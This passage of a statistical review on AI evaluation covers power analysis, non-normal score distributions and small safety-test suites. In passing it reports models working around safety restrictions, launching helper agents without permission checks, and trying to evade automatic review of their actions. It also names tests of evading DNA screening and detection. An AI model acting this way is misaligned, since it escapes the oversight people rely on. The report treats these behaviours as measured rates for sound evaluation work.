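| Shape of the differences | Kurtosis | Coverage of the 95% interval | Coverage of the one-sided 95% bound |
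|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Normal | 3 | 95% | 95% |
| Laplace | 6 | 78% | 85% |
| Exponential | 9 | 67% | 79% |
| Two values, one in 20 tasks much worse | 18 | 50% | 71% |

The intervals are conservative only for the uniform distribution. For the others, adding tasks can make coverage worse, because the wider intervals in small samples partly compensate for the error. Oppong Kyeremeh and Henderson, in *Evaluation of Robust Confidence Interval for the Standard Deviation under Non-Normality*, cite simulations by Douglas Bonett in which 95% intervals from 25 observations covered σ 83% of the time for a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. That distribution has a kurtosis of 9, so its coverage will fall toward 67% as the sample grows. *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test*, a paper from the statistical software company Minitab, also reports that the chi-square method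 becomes less accurate with larger samples when the data are not normal.

The limits for power are computed directly from the limits for σ, so they have the same coverage problems. For symmetric differences, the error in the power formula becomes negligible compared with the width of the interval, so the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for power also tends to 78% for Laplace differences. The same reasoning gives 67% for exponential differences if the target study is much larger than the estimation study. When the same suite is used for both studies, skewness causes an error in the power formula that shrinks no faster than the width of the interval. In that case, a first-order calculation gives a limiting coverage of about 64% for exponential differences at a power of 80%.

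Another way to see the loss is to ask how many normal observations would estimate σ equally well. Minitab describes a method based on Box's work that matches the variance of S² to that of a chi-square distribution with

r = 2n / [ kurtosis − 3 + 2n/(n − 1) ]

degrees of freedom. Twenty normal differences give r = 19. Twenty Laplace differences give 7.8 and twenty exponential ones give 4.9, so they contain about as much information on σ as nine and six normal differences respectively. If the developer's differences follow a Laplace distribution, the honest interval for power is therefore not 31% to 80%. It is closer to the 21% to 87% that ten normal tasks would give. This calculation uses the true kurtosis, which the developer would also have to estimate.

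The bounds fail when the suite contains none of the rare tasks. In the example with one bad task in 20, the true σ is 0.22, but 36% of suites contain no bad task. In those suites S is zero, so the estimated power and its lower confidence limit are both 100% for any difference.

The contrast between power and its bounds is sharpest when the scores have an infinite fourth moment. If tail probabilities fall off like 1/x³, the normal formula still gives the correct limiting power at a fixed significance level. But the relative error of S² shrinks only like 1/n^(1/3), while the chi-square limits narrow like 1/√n, so the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for σ tends to zero.

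## Simulation studies with known non-normal distributions

Simulation can measure how accurate the power formula is for a suite of 10 to 40 tasks, which large-sample theory does not establish. A researcher chooses a distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, draws thousands of small samples from it, and runs a t-test on each one. The share of significant results estimates the test's actual power with a small random error, and the researcher can compare it with the power predicted by the noncentral t distribution. When the true difference is zero, this share estimates the actual false-alarm rate.

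### Predicted and actual power

*1-Sample t-Test*, a technical paper from the software company Minitab, contains the most direct comparison. Minitab's statisticians drew 10,000 samples for each combination of distribution and sample size and ran two-sided tests at the 5% level. To measure power, they set the true mean half a standard deviation above the hypothesised value (d = 0.5). The company wanted a simple rule for when its users could ignore non-normality, and it published its full tables, so readers can check the rule against the results.

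The table shows some of those results. The "normal with outliers" distribution takes 80% of its scores from one normal distribution and 20% from another with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. The exponential distribution has its long tail in the direction of the true difference, and the beta distribution has its long tail in the opposite direction.

| Distribution | Power, n = 10 | Power, n = 20 | Power, n = 40 | False alarms, n = 10 | False alarms, n = 20 |
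|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (predicted) | 29.3% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Uniform | 26.9% | 54.8% | 86.7% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Laplace | 35.7% | 60.0% | 86.2% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Normal with outliers | 38.5% | 62.3% | 86.8% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Exponential | 20.6% | 60.4% | 95.5% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Beta | 39.0% | 56.6% | 82.3% | 8.7% | 6.9% |

For the symmetric distributions, the prediction is reasonable with 20 scores and very good with 40. The largest errors are cautious, because heavy tails raise power above the prediction in small samples. In the tables, the distributions with outliers have more power and fewer false alarms than normal scores, which contradicts the suggestion in Minitab's commentary that a slightly raised false-alarm rate may explain their results.

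Both effects occur because S depends on whether the sample contains an extreme score. An extreme score increases S along with the mean, so a sample that contains one is rarely significant, whether or not there is a true difference. A sample without extreme scores usually has an S well below σ. If there is a true difference, the small S makes t large, so the test detects the difference more often than the formula predicts.

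For the exponential distribution, the close match at 20 scores is misleading, because the curves for actual and predicted power cross near there. Actual power is 9 percentage points below the prediction at 10 scores, 4 above it at 20 and 9 above it at 40. Minitab recommends about 40 observations for extremely skewed populations, but in its table the power prediction is less accurate at 40 than at 20.

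The crossing fits large-sample theory, in which σ₀ is about 0.71 for this shape at d = 0.5, so power rises more steeply as tasks are added. Using this σ₀ in a normal approximation gives a power of 17% for 10 scores, 58% for 20 and 95% for 40. The simulated values are 21%, 60% and 96%, so a simple correction for skewness and kurtosis accounts for most of the error. But the correction requires the true skewness and kurtosis, which are hard to estimate well from twenty tasks.

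These errors matter much less for planning than a wrong σ. The formula calls for 34 tasks to reach 80% power at d = 0.5. Interpolating in Minitab's tables gives about 27 for exponential scores and about 38 for beta scores. An evaluator who plans for 34 tasks would therefore have roughly 77% power with beta scores.

False alarms are a bigger problem. With 10 exponential scores, the test is significant in 10.1% of samples when there is no difference and in 20.6% when d is 0.5, so a real difference only about doubles the chance of a significant result. With normal scores, it makes a significant result almost six times as likely. Minitab's program nevertheless reports that "normality is not an issue" once a sample has 20 observations. It checks the number of observations but not their distribution, so it reports the same for exponential scores, whose false-alarm rate at that size is still 8.3%.

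### Outliers, with σ free and with σ fixed

*Power of the t Test for Normal and Mixed Normal Distributions* (Thompson, Green and colleagues, 2005) shows that outliers can raise power, as Minitab found, and can also destroy it, as people usually warn. The two claims are compatible because they concern different questions.

Thompson and colleagues simulate comparisons of two independent groups of 12. In one comparison, the group means differ by 3. If the scores in each group are normal with a variance of 1, the test's estimated power is 1.00. When they replace 20% of the scores, on average, with scores that have the same mean but a variance of 400, the estimated power falls to 0.21.

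The outliers raise the variance within each group from 1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 400 = 80.8, so the standardized difference falls from 3 to 0.33. For normal scores with this larger variance, the power formula gives about 12%. The increase in σ alone would therefore reduce power by more than the fall in the simulation, and the shape of the distribution offsets a little of that loss.

To isolate the effect of shape, Thompson and colleagues also compared the mixture with normal scores whose variance was 80.8. At a mean difference of 4.5, power was 0.21 for the normal scores and 0.34 for the mixture. Extra false alarms do not explain the mixture's higher power, since its false-alarm rate was only 2.5% in groups of this size. With 48 scores per group, the two power curves were nearly the same.

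The pooled variance, which a two-group test uses to estimate σ², explains this result. Across 30,000 samples, its average was about the same for both distributions, but its variance was 6.56 times as large for the mixture. The formula for the variance of S² gives a ratio of about 6.4 for the mixture's kurtosis of 14.7. The pooled variance was below 16, less than a fifth of the true value, in about 11% of the mixture samples and none of the normal samples.

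Thompson and colleagues attribute these low variances to samples that contain few outliers or only mild ones. Samples with no outliers at all can't account for many of them, because each pair of groups has 24 scores and the chance that none comes from the high-variance component is only about 0.5%. A typical sample contains about five scores from that component, but several of these may lie near the middle because both components have the same mean.

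If a new version of a model starts to fail badly on occasional tasks, σ increases, and the suite loses power to detect a mean change of 0.10. If σ is known and includes those failures, the normal formula gives a power that is about right or slightly too low. But the evaluator has only S, which is below σ in most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, so the power calculated from S is usually too high, even when the formula would be accurate with the true σ.

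### One-sided tests on skewed scores

A two-sided test hides part of the damage that skewness causes, because it adds a tail with too many false alarms to a tail with too few. *An Investigation of the Large-Sample/Small-Sample Approach to the One-Sample Test* is one of several works to note this problem, and it traces findings on skewness and one-sided tests back to Geary in 1947. In simulations by Reineke and colleagues, 250,000 samples per condition show the two tails separately. For a strongly right-skewed population whose results match the exponential distribution, a nominal 5% test gives these false-alarm rates:

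| Sample size | Test for a mean below the hypothesised value | Test for a mean above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 8.2% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 3.3% |

Most samples from a right-skewed population contain too few scores from the right tail, so their mean and S are both too low, which pushes t in the negative direction.

The mirror image of this population resembles the earlier example of an update that slightly improves most tasks and makes a few much worse, for an average change of zero. If such differences have the exponential shape, a one-sided test for improvement on 20 tasks will falsely detect one in 10.9% of samples, while a test for deterioration will falsely detect one in only 1.9%.

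The test for deterioration gives few false alarms, but the skewness also lowers its power against small changes. For a true deterioration of d = 0.25, its power with 20 tasks is 21%, compared with 29% for normal scores. With 10 tasks it is 9%, half the power for normal scores. The skewness raises the test's power against larger deteriorations. For d = 0.5 and 20 tasks, its power is 79%, compared with the 69.5% that the noncentral t distribution predicts.

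Symmetric outliers do not cause this problem. In the same simulations, one-sided tests on 20 scores from a normal distribution with outliers and a kurtosis of 9 have false-alarm rates of 4.8%. A one-sided test therefore remains reasonable for heavy-tailed differences if the two tails are alike.

Zumbo and Jennings (2002), in *The Robustness of Validity and Efficiency of the Related Samples t-Test*, studied outliers in paired differences more systematically. They built 27 distributions by mixing a normal distribution with 1%, 8% or 15% of scores from a second one, whose mean and standard deviation they varied. They ran 30,000 two-sided tests for each distribution and sample size (8 to 128 pairs). About three quarters of the false-alarm rates were between 4.5% and 5.5%.

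The serious exceptions had outliers mainly on one side. In the worst case, 15% of the differences came from a distribution whose mean was shifted by three standard deviations and whose spread was three times as wide. The false-alarm rate was 9.0% with 8 or 16 pairs, 7.4% with 32 and 5.6% with 128. Symmetric outliers again raised power in very small samples. For example, with 8 pairs and d = 0.5, power was 30.0% for one such distribution and 24.7% for normal differences.

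Zumbo and Jennings conclude that power for medium and large effects stays close to its value for normal data as long as the false-alarm rate does. But they report power only for combinations whose false-alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.5%, so their power tables omit most combinations with the heaviest one-sided contamination. Minitab's results for skewed scores suggest that the larger errors would have been in those omitted combinations.

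An evaluator can't, in general, use skewness and kurtosis alone to look up the error that non-normality causes. Lee and Gurland showed this in 1977 with three distributions, described by Zumbo and Jennings, that had the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis but gave the t-test different false-alarm rates. Higher moments also matter in small samples, and no small suite can estimate them.

### Populations built from real scores

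Textbook distributions may be closer to normal than real data are. Bradley (1980), in *Nonrobustness in classical tests on means and variances*, used an L-shaped population modelled closely on measurements from a routine experiment, with most scores bunched together and a long tail on the right. He drew 150,000 samples of eight scores and tested each sample's mean against the true population mean. At a nominal level of 5%, the false alarm rate was 42.8% for the test for a lower mean, 0.4% for the test for a higher mean, and 42.8% for the two-sided test.

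A stricter significance level hardly helped. At a nominal 0.1%, the test for a lower mean still gave false alarms 31% of the time. These rates are consistent with a population that has roughly a tenth of its scores in the tail, since a sample of eight would then miss the tail entirely about 43% of the time. Missing the tail would have much the same effect on t as in Novak's example.

The problem goes away as the sample grows, but slowly. *Nonrobustness in Z, t, and F tests at large sample sizes* (Bradley, 1980) covers sample sizes up to 1,024. According to Zumbo and Jennings' summary of Bradley's work, the two-sided one-sample test needed 128 scores from the L-shaped population before its false-alarm rate fell between 2.5% and 7.5%, which is within half of the nominal 5%. The test for a lower mean needed 256.

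Paired comparisons did far better. When Bradley paired scores from the L-shaped population with correlated scores from a bell-shaped one, the false-alarm rates at the 5% level were all between 3.3% and 7.5%, even with only 16 pairs. Subtracting one set of scores from the other can remove much of the skewness they share. If swapping the labels of two model versions would make no difference, their paired differences are exactly symmetric, however skewed the scores are.

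A developer who compares one model's average score with a fixed safety threshold has no such protection, because the test uses the raw scores. If the model is perfectly safe on most tasks and fails badly on a few, the scores are skewed to the left. The developer is then prone to conclude wrongly that the average is above the threshold. A comparison between two versions is less prone to this error, but it can fail in the same way if the update causes large score changes on only a few tasks.

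Bradley's population is a single extreme case. In 1989, Theodore Micceri examined over 400 large data sets of educational and psychological scores and found that few resembled a normal distribution. In 1992, Shlomo Sawilowsky and R. Clifford Blair drew samples from eight of these real score distributions and found that the two-group t-test's false-alarm rate stayed reasonably close to its intended level when the test was two-sided and the groups were fairly large and equal in size. The test failed mostly in extremely skewed populations. Its power was close to what normal theory predicts, although rank-based tests often had more.

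Miles (1997), in *A comparison of independent samples t-test, approximate randomization test and bootstrap randomization*, repeated the exercise with the same eight shapes and found that the false-alarm rate departed from 5% by more than earlier studies had reported. For roughly symmetric shapes, the rate was between 4.5% and 5.5% once the two groups had at least 20 scores in total. For skewed shapes, this took at least 30 to 40 scores.

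These totals look much smaller than the 128 or 256 scores in Bradley's work, partly because the designs differ. When two groups have the same size and shape, the skewness of their sample means cancels in the difference between them, which doesn't happen in a one-sample test. Evaluators therefore can't apply the favourable results for two equal groups to a comparison with a fixed threshold or to skewed paired differences.

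### The bounds on power

None of these studies computed confidence bounds on power from non-normal scores. Their results for variances apply to such bounds, because Taylor and Muller's bounds for a chosen difference are confidence limits for σ² converted to power.

Bradley drew 10,000 samples of eight scores from his L-shaped population and tested the population variance against its true value in each. The two-sided chi-square test at the 5% level rejected the true value 55.4% of the time, so the matching 95% confidence interval for σ² would contain it only 44.6% of the time. The corresponding interval for power would be equally likely to contain the power that the noncentral t formula gives for the true σ.

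Most of the errors were in the dangerous direction, towards overstating power. The one-sided test for a variance below the hypothesised value rejected the true variance 43.8% of the time, and in those samples a nominal 95% lower bound on power would be too high. The test for a lower mean had a similar failure rate, 42.8%, probably because both tests fail in the samples that miss the tail.

The simulations by Thompson and colleagues allow a similar check for data with symmetric outliers, for which the t-test itself had few false alarms. With 22 degrees of freedom, the upper limit of a 95% interval for σ² is about twice the pooled variance. In the 11% of samples with a pooled variance below 16, that limit is below about 32, although the true variance is 80.8. For a mean difference of 4.5, the resulting lower limit on power is above 46% in all of these samples, while the test's actual power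 is 34%.

Many other samples also give a lower limit that is too high. A rough calculation from the mixture's composition suggests that the limit exceeds the 21% power given by the normal formula in about 30% of samples, and exceeds the actual power in about 16%, compared with the nominal 2.5%. The extra power from outliers at a fixed σ therefore offsets part of the error in the bound, but far from all of it.

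Bounds that use the observed effect start from a confidence interval for d, and non-normality affects these intervals too. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* reports that Ken Kelley in 2005 and Algina, Keselman and Penfield in 2006 showed that the exact noncentral t intervals are not robust to non-normality. Kelley studied the standardized difference between two groups in simulations and recommended a bootstrap interval instead, which resamples the observed scores.

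For one list of paired differences, the large-sample variance formula shows that heavy tails lower the coverage of an interval for d only modestly, but skewness against the direction of the effect lowers it substantially. With d = 0.5, a nominal 95% interval for d has a limiting coverage of about 93% for Laplace differences, compared with 78% for σ, because most of the uncertainty in d comes from the mean. For exponential differences, coverage is above 99% if the tail points in the direction of the mean difference and about 81% if it points the other way.

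With 20 tasks and skewed scores, the one-sided test has a simulated false-alarm rate about twice its nominal value in one direction and less than half of it in the other. The bounds on power fail by more and for more kinds of scores, including symmetric ones that barely affect the test. Adding tasks gradually makes the test more accurate, but it does not fix the bounds.

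## Evaluation records: suite sizes, score shapes and reported power

The errors in the power formula and its bounds are serious when suites are small and scores are far from normal, as in many AI evaluations. Current suites range from a single task to more than 54,000, and most benchmarks mark at least some answers as either right or wrong.

### Suite sizes

Some of the smallest suites test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes two long virology tasks, in which the model plans every step of obtaining a pathogen. Another test checks, for 10 pathogens, whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The model also had eight attempts at a single RNA design problem, which 57 people had also tried.

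Cybersecurity suites are usually larger. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. According to *Section 3*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model on 35 of these challenges in April 2026, and it solved all 35. In June, Compagna (2026) of the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, which Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes as internal tasks for the coding agent Codex.

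| Suite | Size | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 2 tasks | In use; Mythos 5.1 passes the 0.80 threshold on both |
| DNA screening evasion | 10 pathogens, 5 criteria each | Due for retirement |
| RNA design | 1 problem, 8 attempts | In use; scores near the best human's |
| Virus shell prediction | 1,000 sequences, 8 attempts per condition | In use; scores above the reference method's |
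| Cybench | 35 of 40 challenges | Saturated |
| Vulnerability fixing | 200 tasks | In use; 19% of fixes are secure |
| Codex simulation | Over 54,000 tasks | In use |

Developers may stop running an evaluation once models saturate it. Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. Anthropic's judgement that the model cannot replace its researchers now depends mostly on staff's experience of working with it.

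*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that does not compute any statistics for fewer than 15 tasks. Arawjo chose this limit partly because, in simulations, controlling false alarms without losing power became hard at this size. The two virology tasks and the ten pathogens would fall below the limit.

The virology scores were 0.81 and 0.87. If the two tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, a 95% t interval for the average score would run from 0.46 to 1.22, past the top of the scale. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing each task's score with the threshold separately, but its result then applies only to those two tasks.

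### Pass/fail scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% scored at least some tasks by exact matching, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Some benchmarks gave partial credit for answers close to a reference (20.9%), used a language model as a judge (17.1%) or used human ratings (13.0%).

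When every task is a pass or a fail, the pass rate p determines the whole shape of the scores:

variance = p(1 − p)

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

kurtosis = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

A reader can therefore work out the spread and skewness without the task-level results. Compagna found that 59.8% of Fable 5's fixes passed the functional tests but 19.0% passed the security tests. On the DNA screening test, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen in ten.

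| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixing, functional tests | 0.598 | 0.49 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Vulnerability fixing, security tests | 0.190 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| DNA screening, all five criteria | 0.100 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 8.1 |

Neither the functional nor the security scores from the 200 fixing tasks have heavy tails, so the chi-square limits for σ would be only slightly too narrow for the security scores and too wide for the functional scores. The third row is less reassuring, although ten pathogens are too few to estimate a pass rate of 10% precisely.

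Comparisons between two models use paired differences, which for pass/fail tasks can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the models have equal pass rates, the kurtosis of the differences is one divided by the share of tasks on which the models disagree. The last column below gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for σ, computed with the earlier large-sample formula.

| Tasks on which the models disagree | Kurtosis | Coverage in large suites |
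|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% |
| 33% | 3 | 95% |
| 25% | 4 | 89% |
| 10% | 10 | 64% |
| 5% | 20 | 48% |

Confidence bounds on power are therefore least reliable when a developer compares two versions that behave almost identically, for example to check that a small update has done no harm.

For graded scores, the average isn't enough, because two suites with the same average can have very different spreads. Calculating skewness or kurtosis requires the score on each task, but developers often publish only averages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyses the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Only the averages were public, so Chandrahas built artificial lists of right and wrong answers that matched them. These lists reproduce each model's pass rate but lose any information about which questions two models both failed.

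Charts can also hide the outliers that most affect the spread. Anthropic's chart of the RNA design scores leaves out attempts that scored below the median human, so a reader can see the mean of the eight attempts but cannot calculate their standard deviation from the points. Some data on individual tasks are public. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on a community repository called Every Eval Ever, which accepts results for individual tasks as well as averages.

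### Ceilings, rare events and unlimited scores

All 35 Cybench scores were 1, so there is no variation from which to estimate σ. S is therefore zero, and the estimated power and its lower confidence bound are again both 100%. But a model that fails 8% of similar challenges would pass all 35 about one time in 20.

Scores near the ceiling are also skewed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports average success rates on hacking challenges for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 100% and 94% for simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% for evading detection. Because Astra scored 100% in the first two categories, it could only match or beat Sol on each challenge there. If each of those challenges were a single pass or fail, the differences between the models' scores would have a skewness of 3.7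 and a kurtosis of 15 for network attacks, and 2.0 and 4.8 for vulnerabilities.

Irregular describes evasion as "essentially unchanged". How reassuring this is depends on the number of evasion challenges and how often the two models' results on them differed.

Harmful behaviour in ordinary use produces the most extreme score distributions. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety restrictions or launched helper agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a score is 1 for such an event and 0 otherwise, a rate of 0.01% gives a skewness of about 100 and a kurtosis of about 10,000. At that rate, a suite of 20 tasks would miss the behaviour 99.8% of the time.

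OpenAI's simulation was large enough to observe less common events. Futurum Group reports that Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misalignment as Sol, and that it never tried to get around an automatic review of its actions, whereas Sol's rate was 5%. A difference of that size is easy to detect with thousands of tasks. But if a behaviour occurs in only one task in 10,000, even 54,000 tasks are too few to reliably detect a halving of the rate. One model would show about five cases and the other about three, and the normal formula gives a power of only about 16%.

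Other scores have no natural upper limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. One very profitable run can dominate the average score. Repeating the simulation adds runs but no new tasks.

Completion times have no natural limit either, but evaluators usually impose one. In Anthropic's RNA test, for instance, the model had two hours of tool use per attempt. A limit guarantees that the recorded times have a finite variance and fourth moment, so the theory for infinite moments no longer applies to them. However, scores pile up at the limit, and the records don't show how much longer those attempts would have taken. Compagna found that Fable 5 ran out of time more often than any earlier model on the leaderboard. In a pass/fail suite,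 a timeout counts as a failure even if the model would have finished a minute later.

### Groups of related tasks

A suite with many tasks can hold much less information than its size suggests. Miller corrects the standard error of a mean score for groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text:

(corrected standard error)² = (usual standard error)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

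Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the mean score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products cancel and the correction disappears.

Miller applied this to real results for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the factor by which the standard error increased gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

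| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third of RACE-H's. If paired differences between two models were as correlated within groups as raw scores are, using DROP's full 9,622 questions as n in the power formula would make the noncentrality parameter three times too large. The differences may be less correlated than raw scores, because subtraction removes the difficulty that both models share.

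For small suites, the simplest remedy is to average each group into one score. The DNA screening test yields 50 results, but these come from scoring the same ten designs on five criteria, so n is 10. Every model in Anthropic's comparison got the maximum score on two of the criteria, so those two can't distinguish between models.

Grouping may become more of a problem as evaluators generate tasks automatically. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of benchmarks used synthetic examples to increase their size.

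Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to select tasks, and only 7.0% used random sampling alone. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data were easily available, and 27.0% did so in part. Relying on easily available data can bias a result, and the standard error does not measure that bias. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

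### Small groups of people

The smallest samples come from tests that involve people. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome the gap in expertise.

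Five teams are barely enough to test that conclusion. With two teams in one group and three in the other, a t-test has 3 degrees of freedom and reaches 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 3.9 standard deviations. A rank-based test could never reach significance at the 5% level, because there are only ten ways to choose which two teams are the specialists. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three others, the one-sided P value would be 0.10. The exercise also produced evidence that does not depend on a test. For instance, one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure, and specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had missed.

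Expert ratings have a similar problem. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to 3 on Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale, and a third gave it 0. If the scores were 3, 3 and 0, their mean is 2 and the 95% t interval runs from −2.3 to 6.3, which covers the entire scale.

Anthropic considers a model's capability notable if its average score on the RNA problem exceeds the 75th percentile of the 57 people who tried it. Even with 57 participants, this benchmark is rough. If they were a random sample of experts, the 75th percentile among all such experts could plausibly lie anywhere between the 36th and the 50th of their scores, ranked from lowest to highest.

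### Miller's formula for the number of tasks

Miller gives evaluators a formula for deciding how many questions they need. In the notation used so far, with Δ for the difference worth detecting, it reads

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/R_A + σ_B²/R_B) / Δ².

The first bracket contains two normal cut-offs, 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 for 80% power. The second bracket is the variance of the paired differences. In it, ω² measures how much the true gap between models A and B varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again. R_A and R_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per question.

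A significant result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the observed difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The difference worth detecting must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the models' answers do not vary between runs. A suite then needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power. Using the noncentral t distribution would add about two questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. Most of the suites for dangerous capabilities contain fewer.

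Solving the formula for Δ gives the smallest difference that a suite of fixed size can detect with 80% power. The table lists this value for some real suite sizes, assuming the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Tasks | A suite of this size | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | DNA screening evasion | 44 points |
| 35 | Cybench, as run by Anthropic | 24 points |
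| 200 | Vulnerability fixing | 10 points |
| 14,042 | MMLU | 1.2 points |

The first figure is too optimistic, because the t-test on ten tasks needs a difference of about 50 points. At the other extreme, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU ranking were not significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. Those gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. The analysis could not pair the models' answers by question, and a paired test would probably have had more power.

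The evalci software library, which Chandrahas released in 2026, includes a function that calculates the number of tasks for a given power, or the power for a given number of tasks. By default it uses a normal approximation for two separate pass rates. The standard formula of this kind is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

For pass rates of 50% and 60%, this gives 385 tasks for 80% power. If both models are tested on the same tasks and their results differ on only 20% of them, the variance of the paired differences is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and Miller's formula gives 150 tasks. An evaluator who uses the default for a paired comparison could run more than twice as many tasks as necessary.

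Chandrahas also offers a simulation option, in which the user specifies the share of tasks whose difficulty affects both models alike. This can bring the result closer to a paired calculation, but the user has to guess the share or estimate it from earlier results. Chandrahas describes the setting as only indicative.

### What evaluators report

Most benchmark papers do not include a power calculation. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that many comparisons lack the analysis needed for strong claims, but that this does not mean every reported difference is noise. Arawjo's statement that only 16% report any statistics is slightly broader than what Bean and colleagues found.

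The figure is approximate because reviewers had to judge each paper. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the categorical questions was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement). The review also stops in 2024 and excludes developers' system cards. Anthropic's September card does better in places, giving 95% bootstrap intervals for two of the biology tests and an interval from 158.2 to 169.0 around the model's score of 162.0 on an index of general capability.

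A confidence interval cannot capture every source of error in a comparison. Anthropic recently updated its software for a multiple-choice virology test, and the order of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these changes as meaningful, which suggests that differences of 0.03 or 0.04 on this test should be given little weight, even if a larger set of questions made them statistically significant.

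According to Arawjo, guidelines recently proposed by NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and for corrections for errors made by language models used as judges. Arawjo objects that the guidelines do not specify which methods to use for small suites. The popular commercial tools Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo did not quantify uncertainty when Arawjo examined them.

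Reuel and colleagues make the most detailed request for power calculations. They collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation and condensed them into a checklist. It asks evaluators to justify the number of tasks and runs with a power analysis or some other argument, and to report the smallest effect they could detect. Other items cover the significance level, multiple comparisons, related tasks, ceiling effects and the assumed distribution of the scores. The checklist also asks evaluators to explain how they checked these assumptions and how a violation would change the interpretation.

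These items are proposals for an expert panel to discuss, and current practice is far from meeting them. Reuel and colleagues also checked the public documentation of 635 benchmarks against a simpler list of fields. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the listed information, and none had a link to a preregistered plan.

Miller's formula, evalci's power function and the Evaluation Cards checklist do not include a confidence bound on power. Miller suggests estimating the variances from earlier evaluations, but those estimates then enter the formula as if they were exact. The checklist covers the uncertainty of the scores but not of the power. ReasonBENCH's chi-square planning rule comes closer, but it applies only to repeated runs on a fixed benchmark.

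The omission is minor for large evaluations. If Miller's variance of 1/9 were estimated from 1,000 independent questions with normally distributed differences, using its upper 97.5% confidence limit would raise the required number of questions from 969 to about 1,060. If it were estimated from 20 tasks, the required number would rise to about 2,070.

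## Simulation studies with AI evaluation scores

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 test statistical methods on the kinds of scores AI evaluations produce. Like the classical simulations, they need a known true average, so the researchers either chose it or drew small subsets from a large benchmark. For paired comparisons of two models, the t-test gave about the intended number of false alarms or fewer. Intervals for a single model's pass rate did much worse, mostly because small suites often give the same result on every task.

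### Intervals that shrink to nothing

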